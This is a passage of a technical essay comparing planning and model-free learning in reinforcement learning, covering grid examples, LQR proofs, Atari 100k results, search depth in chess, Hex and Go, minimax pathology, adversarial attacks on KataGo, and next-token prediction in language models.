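For a single goal, stored distances take no more room than the rules. But the 400 facts don't depend on the goal, so they remain true when it changes. The planner starts at the new goal and works outwards, marking the cells one step away, then two, until it reaches the player. This takes some computation but no new experience. The learner that stores distances needs 100 new numbers.

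The planner's distances also always agree with each other, because it works them out from the moves. Until experience corrects it, a learned table of distances can put neighbouring cells on an open grid at 3 and 9 steps from the same goal, which is impossible.

A distance learner can have a useful bias too. On an open grid, the distance between two cells is the difference between their rows plus the difference between their columns. A learner that found this formula would not need a table of distances, but the formula would be wrong for any two cells where a wall blocked every shortest path between them.

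### Adding a wall

Suppose a wall now separates the fifth and sixth columns in the top nine rows, leaving a gap in the bottom row. It blocks nine moves right and nine left, which changes 18 of the planner's 400 facts and 4,050 of the 10,000 distances. The trip from the top left corner to the top right corner grows from 9 steps to 27.

When the planner hits the wall, it corrects its record of what that move does and plans again. It may hit several sections of the wall before it finds the gap, but each correction affects all its later plans.

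Stored distances take longer to correct. Suppose the goal is the top right corner. Whenever the player stands in a cell, it resets that cell's distance to one more than the smallest distance among the neighbours it can still reach. The cell just left of the wall in the top row had a distance of 5, and the correct distance is now 23. Its reachable neighbours still have a distance of 6, so the first correction raises it only to 7. The neighbours' distances depended on this cell, so they must rise before it can rise again. Each correction adds at most 2, so the player must correct this cell at least nine times, and most other cells left of the wall need corrections too.

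Model-free learners can speed this up with experience replay, storing past moves and learning from them repeatedly. A player that remembered all 400 moves could replay them until its distances stopped changing and matched the planner's, without taking another step. Its memory would contain the same 400 facts as the planner's model. Much of the planner's advantage therefore comes from reusing experience, which a program can do during training without searching when it moves. Replay causes problems after a change because the memory still contains moves that the wall now blocks.

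### Proofs about sample efficiency

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the two approaches on a standard problem in control engineering. The state of a system is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and a controller applies d inputs. The next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

Here x is the current state, u is the list of inputs, and A and B are tables of numbers that the learner isn't given. In the main comparison, the aim is to keep the state close to zero.

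The model-based method applies random inputs, estimates A and B from the results, and computes the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact. The model-free method, policy gradient, repeatedly adjusts the controller in whatever direction seems to reduce the cost. For one family of systems, Tu and Recht worked out how far each method's cost remains above the best possible cost after N trials of T steps, ignoring constant factors.

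| Method | Remaining excess cost |
|---|---|
| Model-based | At most nd / N |
| Policy gradient, simplest version | At least T²dn³ / N |
| Policy gradient, given the exact value of each state | At least Tdn² / N |
| Policy gradient, given the exact advantage of each action | At least d²n / N |

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the controller would normally do. A real learner would have to estimate these values and advantages, so the last two rows make the model-free method look better than it would in practice. Even so, its best version needs about d times as many trials as the model-based method. This is probably because the model-based learner gets n new numbers to predict at each step, while policy gradient learns only from the cost.

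These results assume that the system is linear, that inputs carry no penalty, and that inputs can cancel the current state completely. Tu and Recht needed the last two assumptions to ensure that policy gradient finds the best controller. The formulas describe what happens as N becomes very large, so they may not describe the first few trials well.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, proved that model-free methods can need exponentially more attempts than model-based ones. In their problems, a position consists of many variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the current ones. For tasks that last H steps, the number of attempts a model-based method needs grows polynomially with H, while any model-free method, as they define it, needs on the order of 2<sup>H</sup>, or about a million when H is 20.

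The result depends heavily on how Sun and colleagues define the two methods. The model-based method receives a list of possible models that includes the true one. The model-free method receives the best value function and policy for each of those models, but it can examine a position only through their outputs, so it can't distinguish two positions that produce the same outputs. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of functions can reveal the position and avoid the need for exponentially more data. A large neural network that sees the whole screen may well avoid it for the same reason.

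The gap nearly disappears when a learner has a separate table entry for every position, as in the grid. Tu and Recht report that, for such tables, the best guarantees known in 2018 for the two methods differed by a factor that depended on the task's length, not on the number of positions or moves. Those guarantees apply to one fixed goal under unchanging rules, whereas the planner's large savings in the grid came from new goals and the new wall.

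### Planning first, habit later

Animals seem to use both methods. In a common experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. They then test how much the rats press the lever when it delivers no food. Rats with moderate training press much less, as a planner would after working out that the lever leads to food it no longer wants. Rats with long training often keep pressing, as if they relied on a stored value for lever-pressing, which would stay high until they pressed the lever and received the bad food.

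Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed an explanation in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. In their model, the brain has a planner and a store of learned values, and uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training, the planner is more reliable because it combines everything the animal has experienced, whereas each stored value depends on other stored values that are also poorly trained. With more experience, the stored values become accurate. The planner improves too, but the brain has to take shortcuts in long calculations, and Daw and colleagues assumed that these leave an error that practice doesn't remove, so the stored values eventually become more reliable than the planner.

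The model also explains why actions close to the reward, such as going to the food tray, stay sensitive to the food's value for longer. They require less lookahead, so the planner makes smaller errors. The simulations matched this pattern in earlier animal experiments, but they didn't test whether brains compare uncertainties. The switch to habit depends on assuming that planning has a lasting error. If the planner had correct rules and unlimited computing time, there would be no reason to switch.

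### Atari after two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark tests how well agents learn from little data in 26 video games. An agent is limited to 100,000 decisions in each game, which takes just under two hours at normal speed. Researchers rescale the scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human tester who had practised for about two hours.

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from little data. It learns a model of each game and runs 50 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search before each decision. In 2021 it became the first agent to beat the human tester on both mean and median score with so little play.

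*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) introduces BBF, an agent that chooses actions without searching. BBF trains a large network to estimate the value of each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The method updates the network eight times per decision. So many updates would usually make the network overfit to its early experience, so the method periodically resets part of it and continues training on the stored data.

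A year later, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, introduced a more efficient search and a better way of learning from old data. They compiled these scores:

| Agent | Searches before acting? | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| SPR | No | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| DreamerV3 | No, but practises inside a learned model | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | Yes | 1.94 | 1.09 |
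| BBF | No | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 |

EfficientZero V2 has a higher mean and median than BBF and beats it in 16 of the 26 games. Its higher mean depends on one game, Asterix, where it scored 61,810 and BBF scored 3,946. Without Asterix, BBF would have the higher mean, about 2.32 against 2.23. Asterix scores also vary a lot between training runs. The original EfficientZero's three runs scored about 15,000, 18,000 and 43,000. EfficientZero V2's lead is clearer in the median, which is less sensitive to one game.

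BBF needs much less computation than the original EfficientZero. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero trains for about 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and 512 processor cores, while BBF trains for 10 hours on half of one graphics processor. That is 34 graphics-processor hours against 5, although the comparison is rough because the hardware differs. They also found that the two agents had similar interquartile mean scores (the average of the middle half of all runs). EfficientZero V2 reduced the computation needed for search, and its network is smaller than BBF's.

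EfficientZero V2 has the highest scores in the table above, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called it the state of the art. An agent without search may since have overtaken it. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a searchless method with a higher median and interquartile mean than every agent it was compared with, including BBF.

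### How much of this comes from search?

MuZero uses search but scored below SPR, which does not, so search alone is not enough to learn quickly. Ye and colleagues improved MuZero with three changes, then removed each in turn while keeping the search.

| Version of EfficientZero | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Without prediction of total reward over several steps | 1.48 | 0.55 |
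| Without the correction for old data | 1.48 | 0.84 |

EfficientZero's consistency loss mattered most. MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and policies, which gives it few numbers to learn from at each step. The consistency loss also compares the hidden state the model predicted with the one computed from the next screen. Each comparison involves at least several hundred numbers, so the model can learn much more from a few hours of play.

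EfficientZero predicts total reward directly, because the search needs only the total and the total is easier to predict than the timing of each reward. In Pong, if a player's paddle isn't moving towards the ball, it is easy to see that the player will lose the point but hard to predict the exact frame when that will happen.

The last change is to how EfficientZero learns from replayed games. A weaker version of the agent played the older games, so their rewards can make a position look worse than it is for the current agent. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer recorded rewards from older games and fills in the rest with a value from a new search. In a test on eight games, using fewer old rewards generally mattered more than using the new search value. In Asterix, removing the search value barely changed the score, while going back to a fixed number of recorded rewards roughly halved it.

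BBF shares two of EfficientZero's main advantages. First, its network is also trained to predict its own future hidden states, a task taken from SPR. Schwarzer and colleagues describe EfficientZero's consistency loss as "extremely similar" to this task, and removing it made BBF substantially worse. Second, the two agents reuse their data about equally. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per decision, but each update uses eight times as many examples as one of BBF's.

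BBF therefore learns something about how the game changes but doesn't use it to search. The term "model-free" describes how BBF chooses actions better than it describes what BBF learns. Since the consistency loss helps BBF, which never looks ahead, part of the benefit must come from teaching the network to represent the screen well.

Learning a model isn't enough for a top score either. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* lists seven recent agents, including DreamerV3, that train inside a learned model but don't run a tree search before acting. Their mean scores range from 0.96 to 1.46 and their medians from 0.29 to 0.58, all well below BBF's. Agents that learn dynamics to improve their value estimates have had mixed results. One such agent, in *NASDAQ* (2026), reached a mean of 0.93 and a median of 0.34.

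The most direct evidence for search comes from simulated robots. Wang and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 with 8, 16 and 32 simulations, and more simulations improved performance on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk. But the network also trains on the results of its searches, so this test measures the combined benefit of searching before acting and learning from better training targets. Testing an agent that searched only during training would separate the two.

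BBF shows that an agent can reach human-level Atari scores after two hours of play without search. Search probably still helps, given EfficientZero V2's higher median score and the robot results, but the agents compared on Atari differ in too many other ways to tell how much.

### Biases built into a network

A network's design can also make some patterns easier to learn than others. Monroe and colleagues tested this with Chessformer. A transformer's attention has no built-in information about where squares are relative to one another. The simple solution is to give each square its own learned label, but the network must then learn from examples that two opposite corners of the board lie on the same diagonal.

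Chessformer's geometric attention adds weights to each attention head's links between squares. The network builds these weights by mixing learned templates in proportions that depend on the position. In one head, the weights follow many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end. The designers assumed only that relations between squares matter and change with the position, and did not program these movements into the templates.

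Monroe and colleagues trained small networks with different encodings and had them play without search.

| Position encoding | Parameters | Arithmetic operations per evaluation | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 million | 210 million | 0 | 61.0% |
| Based on the offset between squares | 3.67 million | 210 million | 40 | 63.2% |
| Geometric, smaller network | 2.51 million | 131 million | −4 | 61.5% |
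| Geometric, larger network | 4.01 million | 228 million | 83 | 64.2% |

The smaller geometric network matched the plain one with 68% of the parameters and 62% of the arithmetic. Their Elo ratings differed by 4 points, well within the margin of error of 18. Geometric attention gave a similar reduction when the networks predicted human moves. The playing experiment shows that the right bias can reduce a network's size and the arithmetic needed to run it, but not how many training games the bias would save, because all the playing networks trained for the same number of steps.

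Experiments on Atari come closer to testing that. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, enlarged BBF in two ways while keeping the amount of play fixed. Making the network five times wider lowered BBF's interquartile mean score from 0.84 to 0.72, probably because it overfitted. Training five separate copies and averaging their value estimates raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96. Both enlarged versions had about 200 million parameters, but averaging reduced the random errors in the copies' estimates. The five copies took about eight times as much computation as ordinary BBF. All three versions made two updates per decision, a quarter of BBF's usual number, so their scores are lower than BBF's best.

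Even the type of network matters. Schwarzer and colleagues compared a 15-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some layers, with the older three-layer design. The residual network did better at every width they tried, although the older one had about 50% more parameters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger residual network as BBF's most important component, ahead of frequent updates and resets, and ranks the self-predictive task sixth.

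### When planning should matter less

With enough experience, a learner can find good values without knowing the rules. DQN, DeepMind's early Atari agent, had no model and did no search, yet it reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on these games after about 500 times as much play. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2's lead over other methods narrowed when all the methods had more data. Ye and colleagues found that their correction for old data became unnecessary when data were plentiful.

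This happens faster in some settings than in others. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compared Atari agents after 2.5 million decisions, 25 times the usual limit. DreamerV3 had a mean score of 3.74, against 2.54 for a method that learns a model of the game's dynamics but doesn't train inside it. Learned models may therefore remain useful well beyond two hours of play. The comparison is weaker evidence about search, because DreamerV3 doesn't run a tree search before acting.

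Planning also helps less when the goal is fixed, because the learner has time to store the values it needs. Each Atari game keeps the same scoring and rules throughout, so the benchmark never tests the planner's largest advantage in the grid. Changing the scoring after training would probably favour planners more, as long as they learned the new rewards quickly and their models had kept the information they now needed. MuZero-style models might do poorly, because they learn mainly what was useful for the original rewards.

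Planning can be a disadvantage when good actions are easier to learn than the rules. A thermostat only needs to turn the heating on when a room is too cold, while predicting the temperature an hour ahead could require a model of the weather, the building and the people opening its windows. A learned model may use much of its capacity on details that don't affect the choice, and its errors can lead a deep search to the wrong action. The parity puzzle is the opposite case, since its rules are simple and its values are complicated.

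Simulated control tasks vary in the same way. Wang and colleagues compared EfficientZero V2 with SAC, a method that learns values and actions without a model, on tasks where 1,000 is the maximum score. SAC did slightly better at balancing a pole on a cart, scoring 998 against 947. On a harder task, making a one-legged robot stand up, SAC scored 4 and EfficientZero V2 scored 795.

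## When is more search worth its cost, and when does it mislead?

Planning can reduce the experience a program needs, but it uses computation. A designer can use computation before play to train a better network, or during play to search more positions. The better choice depends on how many moves the program will make, how fast its evaluation runs, and how accurate its evaluation and model are. In some games and positions, a program that searches more chooses worse moves or keeps making the same mistake.

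### Trading training for search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search in Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 snapshots, and rated them by playing them against each other. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at 0 Elo and measure how far below it each network fell.

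With the search fixed at 64 positions per move, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points until play was close to perfect. A player with twice as much training as its opponent therefore wins roughly two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. Jones says this may be a coincidence.

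Jones then varied the number of positions searched on the 9 by 9 board from 1 to 512. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the computation per move. This held until the search was down to a single position, which leaves only the network to choose the move.

Jones found that a network with two layers of 512 units was enough for perfect play. One evaluation of this network takes about 500,000 operations, so a 512-position search takes 256 million. Suppose training took 10<sup>15</sup> operations. At the exchange rate above, ten times as much training should give the same strength with about 17 million operations per move. The extra training takes 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations and saves 239 million per move, so it reduces total computation only after about 38 million moves. A player makes at most 41 moves per game on this board, so that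 is over 900,000 games. For a program that will play fewer games than that, search reaches this strength with less total computation.

Jones was surprised that search could so easily replace some of the training, since search uses so much less computation. Jones suggests this is because search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it across every position the network might meet. But training happens only once, and the program has to repeat the search on every move.

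At the same trade-off between training and search, replacing a 64-position search entirely would take about 34 times as much training. That is feasible for small Hex boards, but the computation needed for perfect play grew sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If this continued, perfect play on a 19 by 19 board would need nearly 300 million times as much computation as on a 9 by 9 board.

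### What another ply is worth in chess

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, ran the classic experiment on search depth, a series of matches between versions of Belle that differed only in how deep they searched. Going from four plies to five added more than 300 rating points, while going from eight to nine added about 120. His matches were short, so luck could have explained part of the decline. Around 2000, Ernst Heinz played thousands of games between versions of the program Fritz that searched one ply apart, and showed with 95% confidence that the returns diminish. In 2013 Diogo Ferreira estimated an average gain of about 66 points per ply for Houdini, a much stronger program, at depths up to 20 plies.

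But a ply doesn't always take the same amount of computation. By Hsu's figures, four plies multiply the work of a Deep Blue-style search by about a thousand, so one ply takes about two and a half doublings. At that rate, Belle's ninth ply gained about 50 points per doubling. Modern programs skip so many unpromising moves that another ply may only double the work, which would put Houdini's gain at roughly 66 points per doubling. The gain per ply has fallen a lot since Belle, but the gain per doubling seems to have held up much better, because programmers have reduced the computation each ply needs.

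The gain from each doubling of search differs in other games. In Hex, Jones's figures imply about 130 points per doubling in the middle of the range. For KataGo in Go, the estimates are about 108 points for each of the first three doublings, up to 8 simulations per move, and about 240 for each of the next six. Jones saw a similar S-shaped curve in Hex, where a very small search adds little, a larger one adds a lot, and the gains stop near perfect play. These figures may be too high, because they come largely from games between related programs, where the deeper version searches nearly everything its opponent does and more.

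Strong chess programs are probably on the upper part of this curve. Most games between them from the normal starting position are draws, and extra depth can't improve on a draw if the opponent makes no mistakes. Extra depth also changes fewer decisions. When Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran the program Crafty to 14 plies in 1997, the last few plies still changed its move in roughly one position in six, but many of those changes were between moves of similar value.

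### Why a small network can beat a better one

As in NoGo, a larger network usually gives better evaluations but leaves time for fewer of them. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied AlphaZero's method in Connect Four and Pentago. If their results carry over to Go and chess, networks up to 100 times larger would have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger in the same training time. They add that a smaller network can still be better when time per move is limited.

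Stockfish takes this choice to an extreme with NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that Yu Nasu designed for shogi in 2018. The version Stockfish adopted in 2020 had a first layer with about 41,000 yes-or-no inputs for each side. Each input stood for one combination of that side's king square with the type and square of another piece, so at most 30 were on at a time. The layer added the weights of the inputs that were on to produce 256 totals.

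Most moves change only one or two inputs. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square from the totals and adds those for its new square. That takes 512 additions and subtractions for each side, while calculating the totals from scratch could take 7,680. A king move changes all the inputs for its own side, so the program recalculates that side's totals. The remaining layers are tiny, and all the arithmetic uses small integers, which ordinary processors handle quickly.

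This design suits alpha-beta because the positions it examines in succession usually differ by a single move. Monte Carlo tree search jumps around its tree more, so it has fewer chances to reuse totals. With the first NNUE network, Stockfish examined only about 60% as many positions per second as with its hand-made evaluation, but it was still more than 80 points stronger.

In *Rapfi*, Jin, Duan and Hang (2025) tested the trade-off directly in Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row. Their network, Mixnet, looks up stored features for each line of up to 11 points and updates only the lines that a move changes. They compared it with conventional networks on an ordinary processor.

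| Network | Operations per evaluation | Positions per second in alpha-beta | Relative rating at equal depth (7 plies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Mixnet | 51,000 | 428,000 | 0 |
| Large Mixnet | 381,000 | 104,000 | 102 |
| Largest conventional network | 5.3 billion | 32 | 415 |

At equal depth, the largest conventional network was clearly the best. But with equal time per move, every Mixnet version beat the conventional networks by 300 to 400 points, even though this comparison used Monte Carlo tree search, which benefits less from the updates. The gap narrowed slightly with more time per move.

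The best size of Mixnet depended on the search method. In alpha-beta, the large version was 82 points weaker than the small one with two seconds per move and 38 points weaker with 20 seconds. In Monte Carlo tree search, the large version was stronger at both time settings. Removing a component that improved the small network's policy weakened it by over 140 points in Monte Carlo tree search and by almost nothing in alpha-beta. Good move probabilities, which are a large part of what a bigger network provides, therefore mattered much less in alpha-beta.

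Jin and colleagues ran these tests without graphics processors, which do a large network's arithmetic in parallel. Leela uses them, so its network can be far larger than Stockfish's and still evaluate enough positions for Leela to search well.

### Leela against Stockfish in 2025 and 2026

The two designs meet regularly in the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish won the 100-game Season 27 final with 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). It won the Season 28 final in September 2025 with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to the same blog's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Leela lost one of those games on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug.

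These scores of 58.5 and 57.5 correspond to a difference of only 50 to 60 rating points. Stockfish's advantage is consistent, but small for two programs that divide their computation so differently. The matches start from openings chosen to produce fewer draws, so the difference may not be the same in games from the normal starting position. The result also depends on how many graphics processors the organisers give Leela and how many processor cores they give Stockfish, and there is no neutral way to equate the two.

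In 2026 Leela missed the final of TCEC Season 29, where Stockfish won 59–41 against Reckless, another alpha-beta program with a small network (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the preceding division, but Blass (2026), in the forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, discounts this because the two played so few games there. He notes that Leela did better in most of its recent finals than Reckless did in this one, scoring between 41.5 and 48 in the six before Season 29. Missing one final is therefore weak evidence that large networks with small searches are falling behind.

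### How much does MuZero need search after training?

Search before each move and search during training each take compute, and EfficientZero's results don't show how much each one helps. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured their benefits separately for MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They used eight tasks, including three simulated control problems, two Atari games, Sokoban and 9 by 9 Go, and switched search on or off for producing training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test. On their scale, 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the complete MuZero.

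| Where MuZero used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets came from one step of lookahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Actions during training | 66.7% |
| Training targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| Both of these and the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it produced better targets and led the agent into more useful situations to learn from. After training, the network playing without search kept about 90% of the full score in the median case, but the results varied widely by task. Search during the final test was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum, and made little difference in most other tasks.

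Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training learned reasonably strong policies, even in Go and Sokoban. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require much planning, including some that seem to.

### Errors in a learned model

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, though most had trained with 50 or fewer. Across the tasks tested, which did not include Go, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. One likely reason is that the model's errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all of a 10-step line right about 90% of the time and all of a 50-step line right about 61%. Each prediction also starts from the previous one, so after one error the model may be working from a situation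 unlike any in its training data.

To test how much the learned model's errors lowered scores, the researchers replaced the model with the real simulator, which makes no such errors. In a simplified version of Pac-Man with unfamiliar mazes, scores fell sharply beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but began to fall only at 3,125 with the simulator. The model's errors therefore explain only part of the decline.

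The remaining problem was probably in the learned policy and values. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action equally, performance fell sharply even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy without search. In the ChessBench tournament, by contrast, Leela played better when it compared the values after every legal move.

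Hamrick and colleagues suggest that MuZero's value estimates were unreliable after actions that its policy rarely chose, because training included few examples of what followed. A search that compares every action will tend to pick one whose estimated value is much too high. Monte Carlo tree search limits this problem by mostly following the policy.

More search can still be very useful when the model is accurate. In MuZero's experiments, it kept improving play in Go, where the model has fixed rules to learn and very many games to learn from.

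### When deeper minimax makes decisions worse

Minimax can make an evaluation less accurate, even with perfect knowledge of the rules. Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered this effect, called minimax pathology, around 1980.

Suppose every position has two legal moves, and a static evaluation labels each position as won or lost for the player to move. Each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose also that 38.2% of positions are lost, the share that stays the same from one ply to the next.

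| True situation | Share of positions | Chance that a one-ply search gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves lose | 38.2% | 19% |
| One move wins | 47.2% | 9% |
| Both moves win | 14.6% | 1% |

When both moves lose, the search must label both resulting positions correctly, because one mistake is enough to make the position look won. It does so 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Averaged over all positions, the one-ply search is wrong 11.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the static evaluation. By the same calculation, the error rises to 14.1% after two plies and 19.3% after four.

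In a 1982 paper, Nau compared two similar games to find out why deeper search can lead to worse decisions. In both, players take turns splitting a board and discarding part of it until one square remains, which decides the winner. In one game, each square's value was random and independent of the others, and deeper search led to worse decisions. In the other, nearby squares tended to have similar values, and deeper search helped.

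Chess is much more like the second version. Positions one move apart usually share a pawn structure and most of their pieces, so a player who is far ahead after one move is usually ahead after most of the others. The evaluation's errors are similar too, and an error that raises every score equally doesn't change which move ranks first. Deeper search also reaches checkmates, where the score is exact, and plays out exchanges that make the static score unreliable. Judea Pearl showed in the 1980s that enough early endings such as checkmate can prevent the pathology.

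In *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (2010), Nau and colleagues tested two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. In all of them, including the chess endgames, they found some positions where looking further ahead made decisions worse. Their simulations suggested that this pathology is more likely when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions have less similar values, and when the evaluation can give only a few different scores.

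### Traps that Monte Carlo tree search misses

Because Monte Carlo tree search averages its results, it can overrate a move that only one line refutes. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied positions they called shallow traps, where a particular move lets the opponent force a win within a few plies.

Suppose a trap takes five plies to close, three of them by the opponent, who has 35 legal moves each time and only one that works. A random game contains all three winning moves about once in 43,000 attempts. Most other games may go well for the player who fell into the trap, so the move that allowed it keeps a good average and the search devotes little extra effort to the refutation. UCT has to find the right replies at several levels of the tree before that average falls much. A minimax search that examines every line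 to five plies always finds the refutation.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that shallow traps are common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. UCT often failed to identify the traps in chess and spent much of its time searching far deeper than it needed to. This helps explain why Monte Carlo tree search transformed Go programs years before it produced a strong chess program.

AlphaZero and Leela largely overcame the problem in chess with a policy network that can identify a likely refutation and direct the search to it, but the search then depends on the network to find the most important moves.

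### Cyclic groups in Go

Go programs have a weakness of this kind that remains even with enormous searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo did.

The resulting adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops only when it is too late, often one move before the capture.

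| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 72% |

The adversary searched only 600 positions per move. At 4,096 positions KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The figures for these two search levels come from only 50 games each, but defending by search plainly takes a great deal of computation. People can use the attack too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

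In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the later experiments, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too few examples to learn how fights around them work. What it learns from ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. The search can't easily correct this, because most of the positions it examines contain the same ring and the network misjudges them all in the same direction. Similar errors in neighbouring positions help protect chess from minimax pathology, but here they prevent the search from detecting the mistake unless it follows a line to the capture or close to it.

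The KataGo team added positions with rings to its training, and newer versions learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these versions and against two defences of their own. For the first defence, they trained KataGo against a series of nine improving adversaries. For the second, they replaced its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

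| Defended program | Search per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 positions | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 positions | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 positions | 78% |

All four attacks used rings, though the shapes and the stones inside them differed. The variations look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks aren't the cause. They suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots.

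A different network design may still reduce the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and tested the network on positions from 24 of the original adversary's games. The attack succeeded 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. But this test used a fixed set of old attacks, and Tseng and colleagues had found those fairly easy to defend against. An adversary that can adapt is harder to stop. None of these experiments covers the much stronger network that KataGo released in April 2026.

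More search did help against some of the new attacks. One adversary won 81% of its games against the program with nine rounds of extra training when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Another beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time at 512 positions by getting it to give away two stones when an obscure rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing. This attack also worked less often as KataGo searched more. According to KataGo's developer, the network's blind spot there is only two or three moves deep, so the search can reach the consequences much more easily than in a fight around a ring.

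## Do language models still need tree search?

Chess and Go programs choose from a short list of legal moves. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token with one pass through its network, much as a game program without search scores moves.

Developers can add lookahead to a language model by training it to write out its reasoning before it answers, or by running a separate program that keeps a tree of partial answers and uses the model to extend them. Models now solve many hard problems with written reasoning alone, but tree search can still help, mainly when a program can reliably check partial answers.

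### A first step that depends on the last

Predicting the next token sometimes requires knowing tokens that come much later. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a minimal task of this kind called path-star. Several arms of equal length lead out from a hub. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the hub and the end of one arm, and must write the path from the hub to that end.

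Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with hub 4 and goal 7:

2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1, 5→10, 8→2, 4→9

The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. From the hub, 4, the path could continue to 5, 8 or 9, and the numbers themselves don't show which one leads to 7. Working backwards is easy, because only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and only 4 leads to 8. The model must therefore trace the whole path before it can write the first step correctly.

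In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. Given "4, 8", it can find the connection that starts with 8 and copy the 2. This shortcut works for every later step without using the goal.

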